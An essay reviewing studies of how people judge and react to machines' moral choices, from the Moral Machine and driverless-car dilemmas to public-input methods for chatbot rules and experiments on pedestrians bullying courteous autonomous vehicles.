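In a well-known study, *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan showed that how people judge a machine can differ from how they would react to it. Their respondents approved of driverless cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of people, and wanted other people to buy them, but preferred cars that protected their passengers for themselves. Researchers who asked only about approval would have badly misjudged the demand for these cars.

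Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, drew a similar distinction in their questionnaire. In April 2026 they asked 200 American adults about chatbots and robots that respond to social situations, such as one that notices when you look confused in a hospital and gives directions. Each person read 12 scenarios and rated, for each one, whether they would seek the service out, whether they would avoid it, and whether they would be glad it existed for others who wanted it. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated being glad for others 0.20 higher on average than seeking the service themselves. The gap appeared in all 12 scenarios.

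This resembles the driverless-car result, but it may arise simply because people can be glad that others have access to a service they don't need themselves. Someone without elderly parents, for example, has no use for an alarm that reports a parent's fall. Mathur and colleagues point out that low willingness to seek a service may only reflect limited need, and they treat the question about avoidance as the better measure of rejection. They also told respondents to assume that the machine performed at least as well as an average human, so the answers concern competent machines, and 72.5% of the sample had never used a robot.

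### The Moral Machine

In the largest choice experiment on machine ethics, participants judged only what a car should do. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a website, launched in 2016, that showed visitors a driverless car that could stay on course or swerve. Each choice would kill a different group of one to five characters. Visitors from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

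The dilemmas varied nine factors. Six concerned the characters: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three were whether the car had to swerve to save them, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Visitors judged 13 dilemmas per session. Twelve focused on the character traits, two for each trait, with the other three factors set at random. The remaining dilemma was entirely random. There were about 26 million possible dilemmas, so visitors almost never saw the same one twice.

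Visitors most strongly favoured humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. The average effect of age was 0.49, meaning the probability of sparing younger characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing older ones. When a young group faces an old one and only one survives, the two probabilities add up to 1, so visitors spared the young about 75% of the time.

That does not mean that 75% of people want cars to favour the young, because the average doesn't show whether many people have a mild preference or fewer people have a strong one. Nearly the same effect would appear if everyone spared the young in three dilemmas out of four, or if half the visitors always spared them and the other half chose at random.

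Nearly half a million visitors also answered questions about themselves. Gender, age, income, education, politics and religion changed the strength of some preferences but reversed none. Preferences varied more between countries. Awad and colleagues found that the preference for the young was weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in one that included much of Latin America.

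The results conflict with official guidance in Germany, where an ethics commission said in 2017 that driverless cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues do not say that governments must follow public opinion, but they predict a strong backlash when a car first sacrifices children, and say that people's willingness to buy driverless cars will depend on whether they like the rules. Their data do not show this directly, because visitors said what the car should do, not what they would do if it did something else. Three of these researchers had shown two years earlier that people can approve of a car without wanting to ride in it.

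The paper also acknowledges that visitors chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries, and that the website presented every death as certain. However, no ordinary survey could have tested nine factors in so many places. The paper also reports that answers from countries culturally closer to the United States were closer to the American ones (a correlation of 0.49), and that people in countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers. These patterns suggest that visitors were not clicking at random, but they are not evidence of how anyone would behave.

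### When equal treatment is not an option

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not say that the car should ignore age or gender. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested how much this affected the answers. They randomly gave 2,352 people in the United States and Britain one of two questionnaires. One offered two options for each feature, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The other added the option of treating both groups equally.

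When respondents had two options, their answers closely matched the Moral Machine results, and 87.7% chose to save women. When they had three options, 97.9% chose equal treatment.

People may have liked the third option because it did not mention killing, so Bigman and Gray surveyed another 843 Americans using a version in which the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Most still wanted it to ignore gender (92.6%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In a survey of 993 more people, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only factors such as the number of lives over one that also considered personal features.

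They also ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white characters. The totals might have shown a racial bias, but that would not mean that people want cars on the road that discriminate by race.

In a reply printed with Bigman and Gray's comment, Awad and colleagues objected to the wording, since treating children and the elderly equally could just as accurately be described as killing them indiscriminately. They noted that the less flattering wording in the second survey had lowered support for equality by 16 to 27 points on half the questions. They also argued that visitors who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it themselves, because the options in each dilemma always differed in at least one other way. If millions had done so, the average effect of age would have been close to zero.

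Their better evidence came from a page that some visitors saw after their 13 dilemmas. It had a slider for each factor, such as one with a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and visitors could choose equal treatment by moving it to the middle. Among 585,531 users, the middle was the most common position for gender and fitness, but not for species, number of lives, age or obeying the law. The only clear mismatch between the sliders and the dilemmas was on social status, where visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but asked for equal treatment on the slider.

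However, each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's own preference, based on the dilemmas they had just judged, which may have kept people close to their earlier choices. The pattern was similar among people who had moved the slider in question. This reduces the concern, but people often move only a short way from a suggested starting point.

The two sides agree that most people, when given the option, want cars to ignore gender, fitness and social status, but they disagree about age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted children and the elderly treated equally, whereas the slider responses clearly favoured the young. Until this conflict is resolved, the figure of 0.49 is poor evidence that people want cars that favour the young.

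### The same act by a human and by a machine

People who condemn what a robot did may object to the robot or to the act. To find out which, researchers describe the same act twice and change only who performs it.

Bertram Malle and colleagues asked people to judge how a repairman or a repair robot responded to a runaway train in a coal mine. Either could divert the train away from four miners and towards one. People blamed the human for diverting the train and the robot for failing to divert it, which suggested that they hold robots to a more utilitarian norm.

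The finding is less secure than it first appeared. In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with 200 people and found only a slight, statistically insignificant difference in the same direction. If they split the participants among four versions (human or robot, diverting or not), each group had only about 50 people, so they could easily have missed a real difference. They found a stronger difference in a later experiment, which added a family tie between whoever was at the switch and the person on the track.

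In their own project, which covered dozens of scenarios, they randomly assigned 5,904 Americans to read about either a human or a machine doing the same thing. They concluded that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. Judgements of a machine depended mainly on how much harm people thought it had done, while judgements of a human depended on harm and intention together.

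People judge humans more leniently than machines in accidents, but they can judge machines more leniently when an act seems deliberate. They were willing to excuse a human driver completely in a clear accident, but not a driverless car. They condemned a biased hiring decision more strongly when a human made it, though they also gave a human more credit for correcting one. Hidalgo and colleagues found no general prejudice against machines. People objected more to machines than to humans monitoring school attendance, but more to humans than to machines watching an airport terminal, and they made no distinction between the two for cameras in shopping malls.

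A designer therefore cannot assume that evidence about human drivers applies to a driverless car. Even the word "robot" may be too vague, because respondents given no description have to imagine what the robot looks like, and they may imagine different things. *Moral Uncanny Valley* (Laakasuo, 2021) compared how people judged identical moral choices made by humans and by robots that looked more or less uncanny. According to Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception*, people found the decisions of a human and an ordinary-looking robot equally acceptable, but a robot's appearance affected how they judged its decisions. Laakasuo suggests that humanlike machines seem eerie because people cannot tell whether to treat them as animals, humans or tools.

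In *Evaluating human perception of value-laden decisions made by a humanoid robot*, Ciupińska and colleagues (2024) had a robot called iCub describe 30 household scenarios aloud to participants in person. In each scenario, the robot's actions infringed on freedom, privacy or social norms to some degree. Participants were most willing to tolerate infringements of freedom and least willing to tolerate breaches of social norms, with privacy in between. This order was the same when a human took the robot's place. Participants also took longer to answer when the violation was more serious.

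This is compatible with the findings of Hidalgo and colleagues, since people may rank kinds of misconduct in the same order for machines and humans but blame them to different degrees. The ranking calls for some caution because it is hard to make scenarios about different values equally serious, and a mild restriction on someone's freedom is easier to tolerate than a gross breach of manners. Participants' tolerance also does not show that restricting freedom passes the autonomy test, since people can tolerate something without consenting to it.

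### Predicting what people will accept

Most surveys cover only a few uses of AI. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans about 100 uses, ranging from help with office emails to decisions about criminal sentences. Each person saw 12 uses. For each one, they ticked which of five qualities applied (risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural and reducing accountability), then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7. The average ratings ranged from 1.31 for letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant.

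The researchers then left out one use at a time, fitted a formula to the other 99, and used it to predict the average rating of the missing one. The five qualities predicted 91.4% of the variance in average ratings between uses, while risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6%. People may therefore reject something they consider safe and useful because it seems dishonest or unnatural.

The 91.4% is less impressive than it sounds because it is based on averages over about 70 people each, which smooth out individual disagreement. Among individual ratings, differences between the uses accounted for only 36.7% of the variance. The same people also gave both sets of answers, so someone who disliked a use may have ticked "risky" to be consistent.

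Eriksson and colleagues checked for this by giving equal weight to the people who found a use acceptable and the people who did not when they measured its five qualities. The share of variance predicted fell to 46.6%, which is still substantial for such a strict check but slightly below the 50% threshold they had set in advance for their main test.

A designer could use these results to forecast, with little effort, which applications will provoke objections. The results don't measure what people would do if a company went ahead anyway, so they cannot settle a test proposition about people's reactions. They also don't show whether the public is right. Respondents rated it fairly acceptable (5.24) to shut down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to continue existing, but some may not have believed the claim.

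The forecast could also go out of date. People with more experience of AI were somewhat more accepting (a correlation of 0.22). Experience may make people more accepting, or people who already accept AI may use it more, and a single survey is not enough to tell which.

### Answers that change on repetition

A single survey is enough only if people would give the same answers later. *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking the same people ten times which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In controversial cases, participants changed their answers around 10 to 18% of the time.

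In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version with 1,410 participants and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. The patients differed in up to eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of them appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them. On average, participants changed their answers 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the features pulled in different directions.

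Some of the changes in people's answers are presumably due to inattention. But people changed their answers more when they found a case difficult or weighed many features, so inattention cannot be the whole explanation. Many participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired or have worked out what mattered to them. A designer should ignore the effects of fatigue and respect a considered change of mind, but the recorded choices look the same in both cases.

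How much this matters depends on how the data are used. Suppose one answer in ten is a random slip. If people would spare the young 75% of the time without slips, the slips reduce this to 70%, because more answers slip away from the majority choice than towards it. The average effect falls from 0.50 to 0.40. In general, a slip rate of e shrinks an effect to 1 − 2e times its true size. In a large survey, random slips therefore make a real preference look weaker but do not create a false one.

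Inconsistent answers affect models of individual people more. When Keswani and colleagues trained one kind of model to predict each participant's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent way of deciding both shifted than for people who were stable in both. For the siren test, slips in people's answers matter most when the result is close, for example if the policy fails once half of drivers stop yielding and the survey finds 48% or 52%.

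Averaging cannot correct a shift that affects everyone in the same direction. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) reports that moral judgements can reverse completely when researchers change the task people use to give their answers. The reversals occurred both between groups and within the same people, and were more common among those who trusted their intuition. The paper concludes that people sometimes construct a moral judgement on the spot, to suit the task. If so, a larger sample would only give a more precise answer to one version of the question. In their reply on equal treatment, Awad and colleagues similarly suggest that the two surveys may have drawn out different parts of preferences that people had not yet settled.

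### Reasons that choices leave out

Unlike an action plan, which includes an agent's reasons, a choice experiment records only the choice. To learn the reasons for such choices, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation. They asked each person to imagine sitting on a hospital committee, choose between patients in three comparisons, and explain the choices. Two of the comparisons came from Boerstler and colleagues' study of changing answers, and participants split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

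People who valued the same feature often did so for different reasons. Some gave priority to patients who had waited longest because they thought it was fair. Others thought a long wait meant more suffering or greater urgency, and some of them considered waiting time only when it approached the life expectancy of a patient on dialysis.

Half of the participants used such thresholds or otherwise gave a feature uneven weight. One considered only whether a patient had dependants, not how many, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether there is one child or two. The usual statistical model gives each feature a fixed weight, so it would count the second child as much as the first. It would also fail to represent the judgements of people who counted dependants only when the patient was young.

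Four participants changed an opinion during the interview. One had said that a patient's ability to work should not matter, then began to treat it as a sign of quality of life. Six participants said they were unsure of their judgements. A choice experiment would not show this uncertainty, because it counts a confident answer and a reluctant guess the same way.

Choice experiments are still useful despite these interviews. A policymaker can learn from an average whether the public cares about waiting time, without a model of anyone's reasoning. People's explanations are also imperfect evidence, since people may invent a reason after choosing. The interviewers noticed that participants often confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. Reasons matter more if a designer wants a machine to extend people's judgements to new cases. Two people who value waiting time, one because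 of urgency and the other because of fairness, may agree on every comparison in the survey but disagree about a patient who has just joined the list and will soon die.

### From answers to behaviour

Respondents in these surveys did not have to live with the consequences of their answers. Bonnefon and colleagues compared what people approved of with what they said they would buy, and Mathur and colleagues compared what people supported with what they said they would use. Both studies compared one statement with another, so neither shows how far what people say differs from what they do. Bigman and Gray acknowledge this problem in their own work, noting that people often profess a belief in equality but discriminate in practice.

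Researchers have good reasons to ask hypothetical questions. Awad and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody could yet record consumers' real choices about how driverless cars should handle crashes, so anyone who wanted to settle the ethics before the cars went on sale had to ask people. Hidalgo and colleagues add that stories in the news and on social media will be one of the main ways people encounter robots in the coming decades, and reading such a story is much like reading a vignette. Written scenarios also let researchers compare many situations that would be dangerous or impossible to stage with a real robot.

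These replies work best for learning how people judge a machine. If a newspaper reports that a driverless car has killed a child, readers will respond to a short description, much as survey respondents do. The siren test, by contrast, requires a prediction of what drivers will do when they are late for work and hear the sound behind them for the fifth time that morning. Someone answering a questionnaire at home is not under that pressure.

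The answers can still be useful if the designer knows which way they are likely to be wrong. Drivers know they are supposed to make way for an ambulance, and people tend to give answers that reflect well on them, so a survey will probably overstate how many would pull over. If many drivers admit they would ignore constant sirens, the designer has good reason to think the policy fails. If nearly all say they would pull over, the designer has learned much less and would need to watch what drivers do.

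## Choosing whom to ask, and what deliberation changes

Drivers were the obvious sample for the siren survey, because only they can pull over. Most machines affect people in more varied ways, so the right sample depends on the reason for asking. People may belong in it because their reactions change the consequences, because they bear the harm, or because they are entitled to a say as citizens.

A care robot might remind a patient at home to take her medication and message a nurse when she misses a dose. The message helps only if somebody acts on it. If every care robot reported every missed dose, nurses might stop reading the messages, and patients might tell the robot they had swallowed pills they had thrown away. The designer has to ask nurses and patients to find out whether they would respond this way.

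The people who could be harmed are a different group. They include visitors whom the robot records, other patients who wait longer while the nurse deals with a false alarm, and patients with dementia, who may need a relative to answer for them. In this group, the designer should look for the people who would be hurt worst, even if there are few of them.

If a public health service buys the robots, taxpayers can also claim a say, including those who will never meet one. Surveying them requires a representative sample of the population, which would serve the other purposes badly. If one adult in fifty receives care at home, a survey of 1,000 adults would include only about 20 of them. The margin of error for their answers would be about 22 percentage points either way, compared with 3 for the whole sample.

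If 70% of citizens approve of reporting missed doses, their approval may give the health service a mandate, but it doesn't show that nurses would read the messages or that any patient has consented.

### Finding the stakeholders

Designers often find stakeholders through value sensitive design, a method that combines conceptual analysis, research with people and technical work. *Towards a Wave Approach for Value Sensitive Design in Social Robotics* (Schmiedel, Zhong and Eyssel, 2023) arranges these activities in a sequence for designing robots. A team designing the care robot would start by studying the homes where it will work and listing the stakeholders.

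The team then searches the literature for values that matter in this setting, and asks stakeholders which matter most to them. It also looks for values already built into the robot. For example, the manufacturer of the humanoid robot Pepper gave it round edges for safety and large, manga-like eyes for a pleasant appearance. Stakeholders may disagree, for instance if patients want compassion and staff want efficiency. Schmiedel and her co-authors say the team should resolve such tensions before moving on, but don't explain how.

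Next, the team turns the values into requirements, perhaps in workshops with stakeholders. "Privacy" might become a rule that the robot messages only people the patient has chosen. Engineers build the robot and check that it works and is easy to use before the stakeholders try it, since people may otherwise reject it for reasons unrelated to values.

If they are unhappy, the team has to work out why. It may have picked the wrong values, in which case it goes back to the stakeholders. It may have picked the right value but the wrong rule, for instance if patients feel pressured to choose a relative they do not trust. Or the rule may be fine, but the software may not follow it correctly.

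This is a sensible way to find out who is affected and what they care about. But Schmiedel and colleagues recommend it largely as a way to get robots accepted, and acceptance does not make the robot's conduct right.

The engineering standard IEEE 7000, published in 2021, adds questions drawn from ethical theories. Teams ask what benefits and harms would follow if many people used the system (utilitarianism), how it would affect people's character (virtue ethics), and which duties or principles it would put at risk (duty ethics). They also consult ethical traditions of the region where they will deploy the system. For the care robot, the question about character might reveal that patients would learn to lie to it. The question about widespread use resembles the generalization test, but it concerns good and bad effects, not whether the plan's reasons would still hold.

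Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, argue against companies leaving ethical assessment to their engineers, because practitioners can miss problems that arise only in use. Their framework arranges values in a circle, with related values side by side and competing ones opposite. Privacy sits beside security and opposite explainability, since explaining a decision can expose personal data. The framework breaks each value into specific criteria, and stakeholders negotiate where the criteria conflict.

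### Gaps in cultural coverage

A search of the literature finds only the values that researchers have studied. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, reviewed 43 papers on robots in healthcare, education and the home. Their review covered only papers whose authors worked in North America or Western Europe, and participants in the 25 with empirical studies came mostly from the same regions. Two focus groups of ethics experts then checked the resulting list, but experts from the same regions might overlook the same values.

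Larger samples help. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed representative samples in five countries, 15,000 people in all, and found wide variation in what they wanted from language models. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used an existing values survey from 92 countries to generate artificial examples of preferences for training language models. The existing survey covers far more of the world than new interviews could, but a respondent who told an interviewer that children should learn obedience did not say how a chatbot should answer a question about it.

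### What changes when people deliberate

People often answer a survey before they have had any reason to think about the subject. Deliberation gives them information, other people's arguments and time to think. It might correct a mistake, such as the belief that the care robot would tell the whole family about a missed dose. It might also just pressure people into agreeing with the group. To measure its effect, researchers have to survey people before and after, and preferably compare them with similar people who did not deliberate. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one such event, in October 2025, where 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on automated decisions. The lab compared the results with those of control groups.

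Some prominent exercises in public input involve no discussion. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible chatbot answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model applying OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. They never saw each other's reasons, so the results record their opinions at the time, without deliberation.

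The trials of the "Habermas Machine", a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, did measure changes in opinion. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) put British adults into small groups to consider questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person wrote an opinion in private. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election among the drafts, then showed the group the leading ones. Members ranked these and criticised the winner, which the system then revised.

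Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were randomly chosen participants, not professionals, who received some training and were promised a bonus. Participants also preferred the revised statements to the first versions 64 to 68% of the time. In a further experiment, groups ranked revisions higher when the system had seen their criticisms than when it had not, so they did not prefer the revisions merely because they had put more work into them.

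Tessler and colleagues measured division by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60 points, and a higher score means less division. Groups were less divided after using the machine, but not after only exchanging opinions. Support for the majority position grew, although according to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, the revised statements gave minority views more weight than their numbers warranted.

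*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) found that groups can converge without an AI writing their statement. The distance between the most extreme opinions in a group shrank by 0.37 on average in the control condition and by 0.56 when members had first reflected with an AI's help. The overall direction of opinion change was the same in every condition, which suggests that the AI was not steering people. The paper rightly does not treat a change of belief as good or bad in itself, since a group can converge on a mistake.

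The Habermas Machine trials don't show whether the changes in opinion lasted. Participants gave their opinions just before and after a session of about an hour, and some may have gone back to their old views by the following week.

### Choosing behind a veil

People can also reconsider a question without discussing it. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people choose principles for society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will have in it. For the care robot, that would mean choosing a reporting policy without knowing whether they will be the patient, the nurse or the taxpayer.

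Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested the veil of ignorance in five experiments with 2,508 people. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for money in fields of unequal quality. The other three players were computer programs, though in most of the experiments participants thought they were playing with humans. Participants chose whether an AI assistant should help the worst-off players or maximize the harvest by helping the best-off. Some knew which field they would have when they chose, and others did not.

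Participants behind the veil were more likely than informed participants to choose to help the worst-off. In the two largest experiments, the veil multiplied the odds of this choice by 2.6 and 2.2. If half of the informed participants had made this choice, odds 2.6 times as high would mean that 72% of those behind the veil made it. The effect was not statistically significant in the experiment that labelled the options only "Principle A" and "Principle B", so the result seems to depend on describing the principles in words.

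After the round, participants learned that they would have a new field and chose again, this time hypothetically. Some who had chosen to help the worst-off, and had benefited, would now lose by it. In one of the large experiments, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Among people who had chosen to maximise the harvest and would now lose by it, 29% of the veil group and 33% of the informed group kept their principle.

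Many of the informed participants had probably chosen to help the worst-off because they were badly off themselves, so their switching is unsurprising. The veil removed that motive from the first choice, so the gap between 66% and 30% does not show that the veil changed anyone's convictions. The whole experiment took about 11 minutes on average, so it shows only that participants kept their choice for a few minutes.

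Weidinger and colleagues think concern for fairness explains the pattern better than fear of ending up in a bad field. In their first experiment, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. But participants gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have cited fairness because it sounded like a good reason for having helped the worst-off.

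### Combining answers that differ

Once people have answered, somebody has to turn their many opinions into one rule. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, which left 275 statements, then used a formula to choose statements for a "constitution", a written list of principles for training a model.

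The formula protects minorities from a simple majority. An algorithm sorts participants into groups that vote alike, then multiplies together the share of each group that agrees with a statement:

GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s), over all groups g

GAC stands for group-aware consensus, s is the statement and g is a group. Suppose there are two groups, one twice the size of the other, and two statements with the same overall support:

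| | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 98% | 62% | 86% | 0.61 |
| Statement 2 | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

The lowest-scoring statement in the constitution scored 0.723, so only the second statement would have qualified. Reporting just the 86% figure for both would have hidden the smaller group's doubts about the first.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The formula partly answers this, but it protects only minorities that the algorithm detects. The algorithm found two groups in these votes. Disabled people might be spread across both, so a statement that nearly all of them opposed could still pass. Huang and colleagues also chose the cut-off for convenience, so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as the one Anthropic already used for its Claude models. The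 two documents shared about half their concepts. The model trained on the public version was about as capable as the one trained on Anthropic's, and less biased on all nine social dimensions in a standard test.

OpenAI's follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), kept more of the disagreement. Its researchers asked participants to rate criteria for a good answer and write their own. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid unrequested moral or religious commentary, while another was to include relevant Islamic context. The researchers published the full set of criteria and a "core" set of up to four compatible, highly rated ones per question. They say the core set often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives.

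They then used the criteria to score new answers and asked 982 people to rank them. When two answers had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores predicted the crowd's average ranking better, matching it for about 75% of pairs.

Hitzig and colleagues say there is no single correct way to aggregate preferences. That is true in general, but an ethical test can determine how to aggregate them for a particular question. For the generalization test, the designer needs to know how many nurses would still read the messages if every robot sent them. For the utility test, one patient's serious injury can outweigh a slight convenience to many people. Under the autonomy test, if reporting would frustrate a patient's plans, nobody else's consent can replace hers. If 90% of patients agree to reporting, the designer may turn it on for them,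 but not for the other 10%.

### Who sets the questions

The organisers of these exercises decide what to ask and what to do with the answers. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that one critic, Palomo Hernández, argues that anyone who chooses what a system optimises and how it aggregates opinions is already taking a view of what deliberation is for. Another critic, Volpe, argues that aiming for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself.

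Participants may be asked narrow questions that don't prompt them to consider whether companies should build a technology at all. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, for example, brought together 503 people in India and the United States, in partnership with Stanford and companies including Microsoft and PayPal. Its guiding questions were how people should use AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user, and where users see the most value in them.

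The organisers also decide what to do with the results. OpenAI's staff reviewed the proposed changes to the Model Spec, adopted some, and deferred or rejected others. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check the final proposals with the participants. But it had good reason not to follow the rankings automatically, because people judging one conversation at a time could not see the risk of manipulation across millions of conversations.

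Defenders can reply that someone has to frame every inquiry, and that open methods let others challenge the framing. Huang and colleagues let participants write their own statements, listed the decisions they had made, and published the data, so anyone who dislikes their formula can try another. OpenAI also released its data. Openness is a good answer to the charge of hidden bias, but it gives participants no power over what a company does.

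The objection is weaker when the designer only wants to test an action plan, because the test proposition largely determines what to ask. Whether nurses would read the messages is a matter of fact, whoever asks. But the designer still decides which plan to test and whom to count as a stakeholder, and patients may know of a better plan. Before running the survey, the designer could ask some patients what the robot should do when they miss a dose.

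## Observing how people behave around robots and driverless cars

Survey answers are an uncertain guide to behaviour on the road, so researchers also watch what people do. They have tried several methods to study how people treat a vehicle that always gives way, because a designer who wants a car to yield to anyone in its path needs to know whether people would take advantage of it.

*Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a survey in which 493 Australians said they would be more willing to make a risky crossing in front of an automated vehicle than a human-driven one. In *It's just another car driving*, Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and Lee (2025) report interviews with residents of American cities where driverless cars already operate. The most common responses there were extra caution, letting the car pass, and waving or gawking at it, though some people cut the cars off or crossed recklessly in front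 of them. Both findings rely on what people said about their behaviour, not on direct observation. The Americans' accounts are probably more reliable because they were recalling what they had done, while the Australians were predicting what they would do.

### The prediction

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, but if neither swerves they crash. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) applies this game to crosswalks. In its model, a pedestrian gives way to a human driver but goes ahead of a self-driving car. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change*, Millard-Ball explained that the pedestrian knows the car "will not be drunk or distracted" and will follow the law.

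The reasoning comes down to a comparison. Let p be the chance that the car fails to stop, C the cost of being hit and T the time saved by crossing now. Crossing is worthwhile if:

p × C < T

Suppose, using invented numbers, that crossing now saves a pedestrian 5 seconds, and that the pedestrian would give up a million seconds (about twelve days) to avoid being hit. The pedestrian should then cross only if the car fails to stop less than once in 200,000 crossings. Few people would trust an unknown driver to be that reliable, but a car that always stops would meet that standard.

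The prediction depends on what pedestrians believe as well as on how the car behaves. They must recognise the car as self-driving, which The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* notes may be difficult while most traffic is still human-driven. They must also believe that it will stop, which they may learn only from experience.

### Bullying on a one-lane bridge

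Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the idea with an online game. A participant and a computer-controlled car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. Whichever started closer had the right of way, and each participant started closer in half of the 20 rounds. Participants earned 13 cents a round and lost a cent for every two seconds they took.

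For 18 participants, the car was always cautious. It tried to cross when it had the right of way, but backed off if the participant drove on to the bridge anyway. The researchers counted forcing it back like this as bullying, along with blocking it until time ran out. Sixteen of the 18 bullied the car, all of them more than once. Yet only 32% of this group described their own driving as fair, while 91% described the car's as fair.

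Another 37 participants met a car that retaliated. If they respected the right of way, so did the car in the next round. If they bullied it, the car blocked the bridge for about 18 seconds in the next round, so they could earn no more than 2 cents. Thirty-one of them bullied the car at least once, but only 17 did it again.

The researchers call this a Stackelberg punishment, after a kind of game in which one player commits to a policy and the other responds. The car uses the policy that earns it the most while keeping the other driver's earnings down to a limit:

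maximise V(car), subject to V(driver) ≤ θ

V is a player's expected payoff when the driver makes the best possible response, and θ is the limit, here 2 cents. Without a limit, the car's most profitable policy is always to take the bridge first, whoever has the right of way. The formula therefore does not include fairness, which comes from the researchers' separate instruction to punish only drivers who have broken the right-of-way rule.

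The game shows that people can learn to exploit a courteous machine. Participants needed a few rounds to discover that the car would back off, so a survey beforehand or a single observation of each person would probably have missed the problem. But Cooper and colleagues paid people to hurry, and nobody could get hurt, so we cannot infer from the game how often people would do this on a real road. The car also honked when participants bullied it and throughout each punishment. The researchers cannot fully separate the effect of the horn from that of the lost money, although participants' comments mostly mentioned the retaliation.

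This punishment would also be hard to use in a city. The participants met the same car 20 times in a row, but someone who cuts off a robotaxi may not meet it again for weeks. A car that blocked the road to punish someone would also delay people who had done nothing wrong.

### Playing chicken with a real vehicle

In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) used a real self-driving vehicle that did not always give way. They wanted to solve the "freezing robot problem", in which a robot that stops for everyone makes little progress because people learn to walk in front of it. Their vehicle played sequential chicken, a version of chicken in which two players approach the point where their paths cross and, on each turn, each chooses to move slowly (one square) or fast (two squares).

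A single turn shows why a player might risk going fast. Suppose going slow costs one second. Going fast costs nothing if the other player slows down, and C seconds if neither does. If the other player goes fast with probability q, going fast costs q × C seconds on average. The two choices are equally good when:

q = 1/C

If C is 100 seconds, this happens when the other player goes fast 1% of the time. The small chance of a collision makes the threat credible, because there would be no reason to slow down if that player never went fast.

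The sequential game has many such turns. The computer works backwards from the crossing point, so the value of each choice includes what is likely to happen afterwards:

v(y, x) = value of the game with outcomes v(y − a, x − b), where a and b are each 1 or 2

Here y and x are the distances, in squares, of the vehicle and the pedestrian from the crossing point, and a and b are the numbers of squares they move. In the solution, both players become more likely to yield as they get closer, but neither is ever certain to yield.

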